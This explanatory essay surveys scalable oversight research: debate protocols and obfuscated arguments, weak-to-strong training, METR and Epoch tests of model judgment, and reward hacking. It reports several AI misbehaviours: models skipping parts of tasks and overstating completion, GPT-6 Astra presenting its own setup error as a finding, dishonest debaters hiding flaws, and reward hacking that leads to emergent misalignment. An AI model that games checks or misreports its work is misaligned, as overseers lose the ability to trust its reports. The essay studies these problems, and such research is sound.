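Rubrics are better at separating bad answers from acceptable ones than at separating good answers from excellent ones. Two answers that satisfy every item get the same score. A judge can still rank them, so some developers base the reward on comparisons.

*Tournament Style RL* describes a method that gathers a few reference answers of varying quality and ranks them before training. The judge compares each new attempt with every reference answer, and the reward is the share of comparisons the attempt wins. With ten reference answers, for example, an attempt that beats seven gets 0.7, and one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.1. On four subjective tasks, including writing stories and telling jokes, the method did better than existing ones with two models. People who compared the outputs without knowing their source also preferred the method's outputs.

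The reference answers give the score a fixed meaning only while some of them are hard to beat. If every attempt beats all ten, every attempt gets a score of 1, and the model has nothing to learn from until someone adds better references.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) avoids this by making the model's attempts compete with each other, so there is always a winner to learn from. But the reward no longer shows whether the model is improving, because if all the attempts get better together, they still win about half their comparisons on average. The researchers therefore had to measure progress on separate tests.

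Comparisons don't remove the judge's biases. A judge that prefers longer answers will also prefer them in a tournament, and the ranked references will correct this only if the longest ones aren't always ranked highest.

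## Scalable oversight of work the judge cannot assess alone

Comparing answers helps only if the judge can tell which one is better. A judge who doesn't understand the science in a long research report may be unable to score it or rank it against another. Scalable oversight aims to give useful feedback on such work. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the problem as giving an AI system a good training signal for behaviour that people can neither produce nor check by themselves.

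Scalable oversight relies on a judge to assess each case, unlike a unit test or an answer key. It tries to extend what the judge can assess, usually by having AI systems do most of the work and leaving the judge a question small enough to answer. Another talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, expresses the hope that people will rely on an answer only when someone has fully understood why it is correct.

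### How a debate narrows a question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the best-known method. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both models to win this zero-sum game. After training, they can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

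One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early might have picked the wrong place, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the two places, and a debater who changes their answer halfway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

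For a more exact example of the narrowing, suppose Alice claims there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, when there are 11. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 32. At each turn, Alice has to split her claimed total between the two halves of the current range, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | True total | How Alice divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
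|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 26 is not prime, 27 is | 27 |

The judge sees that 27 is 3 × 9 and rules for Bob, having checked five additions and tested one number. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to put it somewhere for her total to add up. A range of a billion numbers would need only about 30 turns.

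*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One model writes a large change to a program, and another, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version is different. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

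### What the complexity result proves

A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution can oversee any problem in NP. Debate goes further because one debater, Bob, can respond to what the other, Alice, proposes. With one turn each, the judge can settle questions of the form "does Alice have a move that no reply by Bob can defeat?", and each further turn lets the question include one more move or reply.

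PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Polynomial means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns in a debate can also grow polynomially, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. Finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one such problem. A novice can't tell whether an expert's move is good, but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

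The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proved that if a debate of this kind can decide a problem, it can do so while the judge inspects a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size adds a fixed number of steps.

These results assume that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the table, Bob had to know the true number of primes in every range. The judge must also answer the last small question correctly, and any evidence revealed must be genuine. Debate is not useful if the deciding evidence stays hidden, for example if the question is whether a coin landed heads and the coin stays covered.

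Irving and colleagues present the mathematics as an analogy. For human judges, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this is true. In their own small experiment on images of handwritten digits, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could not misreport a pixel's value, which makes this much easier than a debate in words.

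### Obfuscated arguments

Debates between people soon exposed a problem with assuming unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several faults in the rules, but they had no remedy when a dishonest debater built an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which was often possible.

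Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, described the tests in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The questions were about physics, and the judges didn't know the answers. When an argument was long and plausible, often neither debater knew where the mistake in it was. The honest debater could say only that there was one somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who really knew of a mistake would be able to point to it.

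Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a numerical version. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, but it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but there is no known fast way for Bob to find out which. If Bob guesses a range, Alice divides it again. Narrowing the dispute exposed the false count in the table, but here it helps Alice avoid being caught. The judge could run the quick test too in this case, but has no such shortcut for many real questions.

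One approach, used in a 2024 protocol, is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. For a program, this would mean documenting why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the version people can judge may be far too long to write out, even if the AI's own computation is short.

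### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, still divides a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Alice earns points if Bob's next estimates, or the judge's verdict at the end, show an error in the direction she named, and loses points if she was wrong.

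Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, of which nine are true, and neither debater can tell which is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and Alice gains little. If Alice hides the flaw the same way at the next level, Bob's error falls to at most one point. Alice now has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates, whereas under the old rules Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw.

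Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can earn at least a certain average reward, whatever Bob does. They also proved that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep Alice's average reward below a limit roughly proportional to how often Alice answers correctly. So if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly.

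A suitable argument has to meet two conditions. Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim in it, and it must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

and the argument is more stable when *ρ* is small. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies support. With 60 studies, 40 are in favour, and the majority disappears if ten of those 40 turn out to be wrong. If the ten are a random selection, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 60 steps fails if any single step does, so its *ρ* is 60.

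The protocol rejects a true answer if Alice has only unstable arguments for it. Its designers prefer this false fail to a false pass. They suggest that future protocols could send exact, delicate steps to a proof checker such as Lean and keep judgment-based debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The proof concerns averages, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. It shows that a good enough Bob exists by describing a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good Bob. The limit on Bob's computing also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per level. Going from two to ten multiplies it by about 84 million, so the proof gives no practical way to weigh 60 studies at once. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability in the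 main theorem.

In online comments, Irving adds that the two debaters need access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would have. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't answer. Irving also warns that the scheme can fail if people's judgments are systematically biased, because people give the final verdict. The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, also depends on good human input and on a solution to obfuscated arguments. Irving doesn't treat the 2025 protocol as that solution, and told 80,000 Hours that there still isn't a good one.

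### What debate experiments have found

In a typical experiment, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge then chooses between the answers. The experimenters know the right answer and count how often the judge picks it. They may compare this with the judge's accuracy without the models' arguments, or with its accuracy under "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back.

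In the early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, the debaters and the judge were mostly language models. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the results show some positive signs that debate makes judgments on standard datasets more accurate.

In 2024 Leike described a related experiment at OpenAI, in which the models had fixed roles and never answered each other. An "honest" model tried to convince a small checking model of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, while a "sneaky" model tried to convince it of wrong ones. The researchers then gave the solutions to people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. As training went on, people got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones and needed less time. When the researchers instead trained a model only to be correct, people got worse at judging its solutions.

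Making the solutions clearer left the honest model well below the accuracy that the same model could have reached. Leike thought this was because the model had to do all its thinking in the text that the checker read, and suggested letting it think privately first.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports more mixed results for debate. It accounted for what judges believed before each debate, since a judge who already knew the answer may seem to have learned it from the debaters. Human judges improved, but most of the weaker model judges showed no comparable gain. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance, since a change that large would occur about 7% of the time if debate made no difference.

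In the original proposal, people would judge some debates and a model trained on their verdicts would judge the rest, which would save human effort. That saving is worth less if models don't learn from debates as people do, although a model trained specifically as a judge might do better than the general models in this experiment.

Weak judges may also do better with a cooperative format than an adversarial one. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of debating. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that strong judges learn from the conflict itself, while weak judges find an agreed conclusion easier to check. These figures come from a single pair of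 models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak judge decide whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward, which is the use that matters most for training. It also summarises a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, including debate, the party game Mafia and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

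None of this is much evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that current models' arguments stop being coherent after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens of points. A model that can't sustain a long argument probably can't use one to mislead, so the problem could appear only when models improve.

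### Weak-to-strong training

Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training instead uses verdicts that contain mistakes and tests whether a strong model can learn the task from them anyway. This might work if the strong model can already do the task and only needs the verdicts to show it which task is intended.

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023, with a small model in place of the human judge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

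1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

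Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. If the student gets 75%, it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so PGR is 0.75. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if it reached the ceiling.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unreliable if the supervisor scores nearly as high as the ceiling. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that in a test of 500 questions, each question is worth 0.2 percentage points. If the supervisor and ceiling were one percentage point apart, one more correct answer would raise PGR by 0.2.

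Performance gap recovered (PGR) is meaningless when the supervisor scores above the ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one supervisor scored 89.4% on a set of moral questions where the ceiling was 86.5%. A student that scored 88% would have had a PGR of about 0.48 despite being worse than its supervisor.

Leike reported that the first results looked very promising. On a range of language tasks, students clearly outperformed their supervisors, even when the student's initial training had used about 10,000 times as much computing power. But students barely outperformed their supervisors on the task he cared about most, predicting which response people would prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will stop working well once models are better than the people who rate them, since the strong model would learn to use only part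 of its ability. He cautioned that this is an argument by analogy, because people are not small models.

Later work suggests that the size of the gap between supervisor and student matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from a supervisor of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. This is discouraging because the method is meant for supervisors much weaker than their students. However, larger students made better use of weak labels than smaller students did.

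### From known answers to unknown ones

Calculating PGR requires the right answers, both to train the ceiling and to score the student. Debate experiments need them too, to count the judge's correct verdicts. But people want scalable oversight for tasks where nobody has the answers, so its usefulness there is an inference:

1. On tasks with known answers, the method makes verdicts more accurate, or makes students better than their supervisors.
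2. Judges make the same kinds of mistake on tasks without known answers.
3. The gap in ability between judge and model is no wider than in the tests.
4. The method still works after a model has trained against it for a long time.
5. So the method will also work on tasks without known answers.

The first premise holds in some experiments and fails in others. The evidence for it would be even weaker if the gains came from judges who already knew the answers, so the October 2026 experiment measured the judges' prior beliefs.

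The second premise is harder to test. Experimenters often create a weak judge by hiding information from a person or using a small model. A person who hasn't seen the physics problem lacks facts that a debater can supply, but a person judging a new theory may share a prejudice with every other available judge, and a debater could win by appealing to it. Irving's example is automated safety research, where AI companies plan to use scalable oversight and people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work. Evidence that judges' errors on the real task were mostly random, or that debaters could correct shared errors, would support the premise.

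In the 2025 oversight games, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger. Developers could limit this problem by having each generation of models oversee one that is only slightly stronger, but mistakes might then accumulate across generations.

The fourth premise matters because most of the experiments measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of arguments, but training searches for arguments that win. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving compared this to training a Go program against an opponent that never improves. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Debate is meant to avoid this by having both debaters improve together, but the judge may stay the same.

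Leike has suggested ways to measure progress without knowing the right answers. Researchers can take a piece of work of unknown quality and add a flaw to it. The altered version is almost certainly worse than the original, so they can test whether a judge with AI help prefers the original. They can also train a model to add flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. These tests only partly show how well a judge would do on work whose flaws are unknown, because planted flaws may be unlike the ones that models produce naturally. For example, OpenAI's bug-finding critic models did well on planted bugs, but they had been trained on bugs of the same kind.

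### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They first took turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and the listener held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by claiming that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

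Irving nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that none of the scalable oversight methods now in use is certain to work at scale, and that nobody can currently prove that one would work even in a simplified mathematical setting. All the evidence comes from models that aren't superintelligent, and he thinks behaviour could change suddenly once models pass human ability. Each point also supports Yudkowsky's pessimism.

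Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about what follows. Irving thinks that the AI companies' mixture of oversight, character training and monitoring could work, though he calls it "very dicey". He hopes that a model which starts close enough to good behaviour will help to supervise its own training in a way that keeps its behaviour good. His new organisation, Resolution, is pursuing several lines of research, not all of which need to succeed. One is theory that could predict, before a model is built, which oversight methods would fail on it. A protocol that provably dealt with obfuscated arguments and biased judges would count strongly in favour of this approach, while repeated failure to find one would support Yudkowsky's view.

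But Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a good protocol might not be enough to refute it. Irving said in the same interview that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and that companies racing each other would find them hard to adopt. He also said that AI development should slow down "now".

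## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment

Scalable oversight would matter less if training on checkable tasks also made models good at tasks that need judgment. There is some reason to expect this, since a model that learns to plan, notice contradictions and recheck its work while solving mathematics problems might do the same when it writes a strategy memo. But training against an answer key never rewards a model for choosing which problem is worth solving, so this skill might not improve at all.

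People who say that skill "transfers" from checkable tasks to judgment may mean only that models trained mostly on checkable tasks also get better at judgment, or they may mean that judgment improves as fast as coding and mathematics do. In either case, the improvement may be in the substance of the work or only in how good it looks. For example, a model's memos could become more convincing each year without becoming more accurate.

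Most of the evidence comes from testing finished models, which makes causes hard to identify. Developers train these models on human preferences and rubrics as well as checkable tasks, and newer models often start from better pretraining. If a new model is better at both coding and judgment, training on code may have improved its judgment, or something else may have improved both. A cleaner experiment would give one copy of a model extra training on checkable tasks only, then compare its judgment with that of a copy that didn't get it.

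### METR's November 2026 update

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

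Results were weaker on METR's tasks that need judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

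These two results are compatible if an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful to METR. For example, it could be competently designed but measure something that METR already measures well. In that case, models have improved at designing evaluations but have not yet produced one that METR's staff want to use.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, which supports the claim that their judgment is improving at least somewhat. The rate of improvement is harder to determine, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

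METR limits its conclusions about individual models in the same way. In a pre-release review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this conclusion mainly on a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, along with information from Anthropic. Training speed determines who wins such a competition, so a strong result is little evidence about judgment.

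### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. People grade the output against a list of requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

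The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

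By November, the leading models' scores had diverged. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

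Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If benchmark skill transferred fully, they should also do about equally well on Epoch's work. Their 17-point difference there suggests that something else matters a great deal, perhaps how each company trains its models on tasks that a program can't grade. But with so few tasks, one or two bad results could account for several of those points.

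Scores like these can also hide progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model could improve steadily on every requirement and still seem useless for a long time, then become good enough to take over the task within a few releases. Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

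### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Epoch's tasks mix judgment with a lot of ordinary technical work. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks, concentrates on questions that people mostly have to settle by argument. Researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic published it in August 2026 (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

| Benchmark | What the model does | What its answers are compared with | Weight |
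|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts, each defending a position | Ratings by expert researchers | 60% |
| ACCoRD | States probabilities or preferences on related questions | 567 rules of logical consistency | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory | An answer key that two experts agreed on | 20% |

The positions in LMCA cover subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. People can rate arguments about these subjects even when nobody knows the right answers to the underlying questions. For example, two people who disagree about whether machines could be conscious can still agree that a particular argument against machine consciousness is circular.

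ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model related questions whose answers should obey certain rules. For example, the probability that some AI systems are conscious can't be lower than the probability that some are conscious and also deserve legal rights. A model that breaks these rules is unreliable on the subject, but one that obeys them may still be wrong. DTBench asks about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where the model deals with near copies of itself.

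A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. Human ratings are noisy, so they expect even an ideal judge of arguments to score only about 85 on LMCA, and

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. This is good evidence that models are getting better at something close to judgment, but a program can check the answers to part of the index without anyone having to judge an argument. Models are already near the maximum on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly. A model that scored 97 on DTBench and 80 on ACCoRD would need only about 64 on LMCA to reach 73.6 overall. LMCA is therefore the most informative part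 of the index, and the best models are still well below its ceiling of 85.

METR used LMCA as one of five test tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The index and METR's result on philosophical arguments may therefore share some ratings, in which case they are not fully independent evidence.

### Whether judgment improves as fast

METR's time horizons grow exponentially and the Conceptual Reasoning Index rises linearly, but this difference doesn't show that judgment is falling behind. The index is capped at 100, so it can't keep doubling, whereas task length has no upper limit. METR's trend is also a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, and there is no way to convert doublings of the time horizon into points on the index.

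A better comparison would use the dates on which models match skilled people at each kind of task. Models already match them on many of METR's coding tasks but not at scoring philosophical arguments, so judgment is behind, but it might be improving just as fast. If a model's judgment always equalled its coding skill of two years earlier, for example, the delay would stay at two years. To show that judgment improves more slowly, researchers would have to find that the delay is growing.

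Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how fast judgment improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research using two skills. The first is choosing small experiments whose gains carry over to larger ones, which is fairly easy to measure. The second is choosing measurements that reflect real value, which is harder to measure. If the second skill improves by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model forecasts AI that outperforms the top human experts in February 2029. If it improves by 3 standard deviations, the same as the first skill, the forecast is June 2027. Both rates are assumptions, so the forecasts don't show how fast judgment will actually improve.

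METR's side of the comparison is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

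Agents perform less well inside AI companies than METR's time horizons suggest. OpenAI staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In November 2026, the company estimated that its agents had completed 46% of those assigned in October, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

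These ratios compare an extrapolation with real use, and judgment is only one of the differences between them. Even an agent with excellent judgment may fail at a task inside a company because it lacks access to a system or doesn't know what two engineers agreed last week. Success on OpenAI's tasks also doubled in seven months, so agents are improving quickly at the messier work too, though from a lower starting point.

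### Looking good and being good

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. He describes projects that seemed to be going well until he found out how little the model had achieved.

Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. For example, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. It tended to skip parts where it was likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check whether it had done them. On large tasks, reports often included long lists of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, that implied the job was finished.

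Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but not reliably. Reviewers often missed cheating unless told what kind to look for, and their quality ratings could be a poor guide to actual progress. Runs in which the model cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. Higher ratings could therefore come from either better work or more convincing exaggeration, so they would be a misleading measure of whether models were improving.

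Greenblatt suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong work more convincing. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch is a more recent example of the same kind of fault. Anyone who read only its conclusion would have mistaken an error in the setup for a fact about the tested models.

There are several reasons to doubt that the apparent quality of models' work is, in general, improving faster than its actual quality. Greenblatt's claim is about rates of improvement, and two successive models from one company are little evidence of a trend. He also found that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than Opus 4.5 at not stopping early. He accepts that his unusual ways of using models make these faults more common, and some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work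 less.

Another objection is that some of the problem lies in the model's reporting rather than its ability. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not. If a simple question is enough to get an accurate report, developers may be able to train models to give one without being asked. Such training would help less with a research plan whose weakness the model hasn't detected.

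Companies also have a commercial reason to stop models from producing work that only looks finished, because customers eventually notice. Greenblatt largely agrees where the faults are easy to notice. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks similarly hard relative to the models' abilities, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. He thinks it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may be little easier than doing it, since customers also struggle to notice faults there.

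### What human ratings can settle

A benchmark built on ratings measures agreement with the raters. In a hypothetical example, an expert labels 100 arguments as sound or unsound and gets 85 right. Three models then label the same arguments.

| Model | Labels that are right | Labels that agree with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 85 |
| As accurate as the expert, with unrelated mistakes | 85 | About 75 |
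| Copies the expert, mistakes included | 85 | 100 |

The perfect model scores lower than the one that copies the expert. LMCA has the same limitation, though its scores aren't comparable with these because it uses graded ratings instead of two labels. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all its arguments. A model would gain points by learning Cooper's tastes and lose points wherever it disagreed with Cooper, even if it judged arguments better.

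Cooper and colleagues had other researchers rate some of the arguments independently. Four to six people rated a set of about 50, then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them. The raters agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be just one person's whims, but researchers in the same small field could still all be making the same mistake.

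As long as models are clearly worse than the raters, rising agreement with the raters probably reflects better judgment, because the models still have many plain errors to correct. This evidence will weaken as scores approach the ceiling. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to reach this point around August 2027.

An advantage of LMCA over most judged tests is that a model can't raise its score by writing more persuasively. The experts gave their ratings beforehand, and a program only compares the model's ratings with theirs. However, LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, not whether it can come up with one. Cooper and colleagues can also have one model write a new argument and another rate it, using the human ratings of similar arguments as examples. They find these ratings fairly accurate but don't yet include them in the index. If developers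 trained against such a rater, persuasive writing could again get an argument a higher rating than it deserved.

Epoch's graders look at complete pieces of work, so their test covers more of what people want from a model, but the work's appearance is also more likely to affect the score. Careful grading reduces this risk. Epoch's graders caught the faulty pilot experiment, much as the maintainers in METR's code study found problems that tests had missed.

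Skill can also be judged by how well the work holds up in use. Epoch's decision to use model-made charts every day is better evidence of real skill than a high mark for one chart, because staff would notice if the charts kept causing problems. Such evidence takes longer to gather for other kinds of work, such as research proposals. Researchers could test Greenblatt's claim more directly by having graders score the same piece of work twice, once after a quick read and again after relying on it for a month. If the first score rose much faster than the second from one model to the next, the work's appearance would be improving faster than its substance.

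## What models learn from exploiting flawed checks

Training can change how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. A model that exploits a flawed check thousands of times might learn only that exploit. It might also learn to look for whatever the grader rewards, or to disregard what people want more generally. The worry that flawed checks damage a model's character rests on an argument like this:

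1. Some training tasks have checks that a model can pass without doing the task.
2. Training makes successful exploits more common.
3. The model learns a general disposition as well as the particular exploits.
4. The disposition affects its behaviour where no check exists.
5. So flawed checks in training can cause bad behaviour in places where nobody is checking.

Experiments with unit tests and rubrics strongly support premises 1 and 2, at least once a model has found an exploit. Premises 3 and 4 are harder to assess, partly because the disposition could be either reward-seeking or emergent misalignment. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to work out what the grader will reward and aim at that rather than at the task, so a reward-seeking model may behave well if it expects good behaviour to score highly. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from training on something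 narrow, such as writing insecure code, and it may lead a model to harm people even when no grader would reward it.

### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which supports both disputed premises. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment's design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

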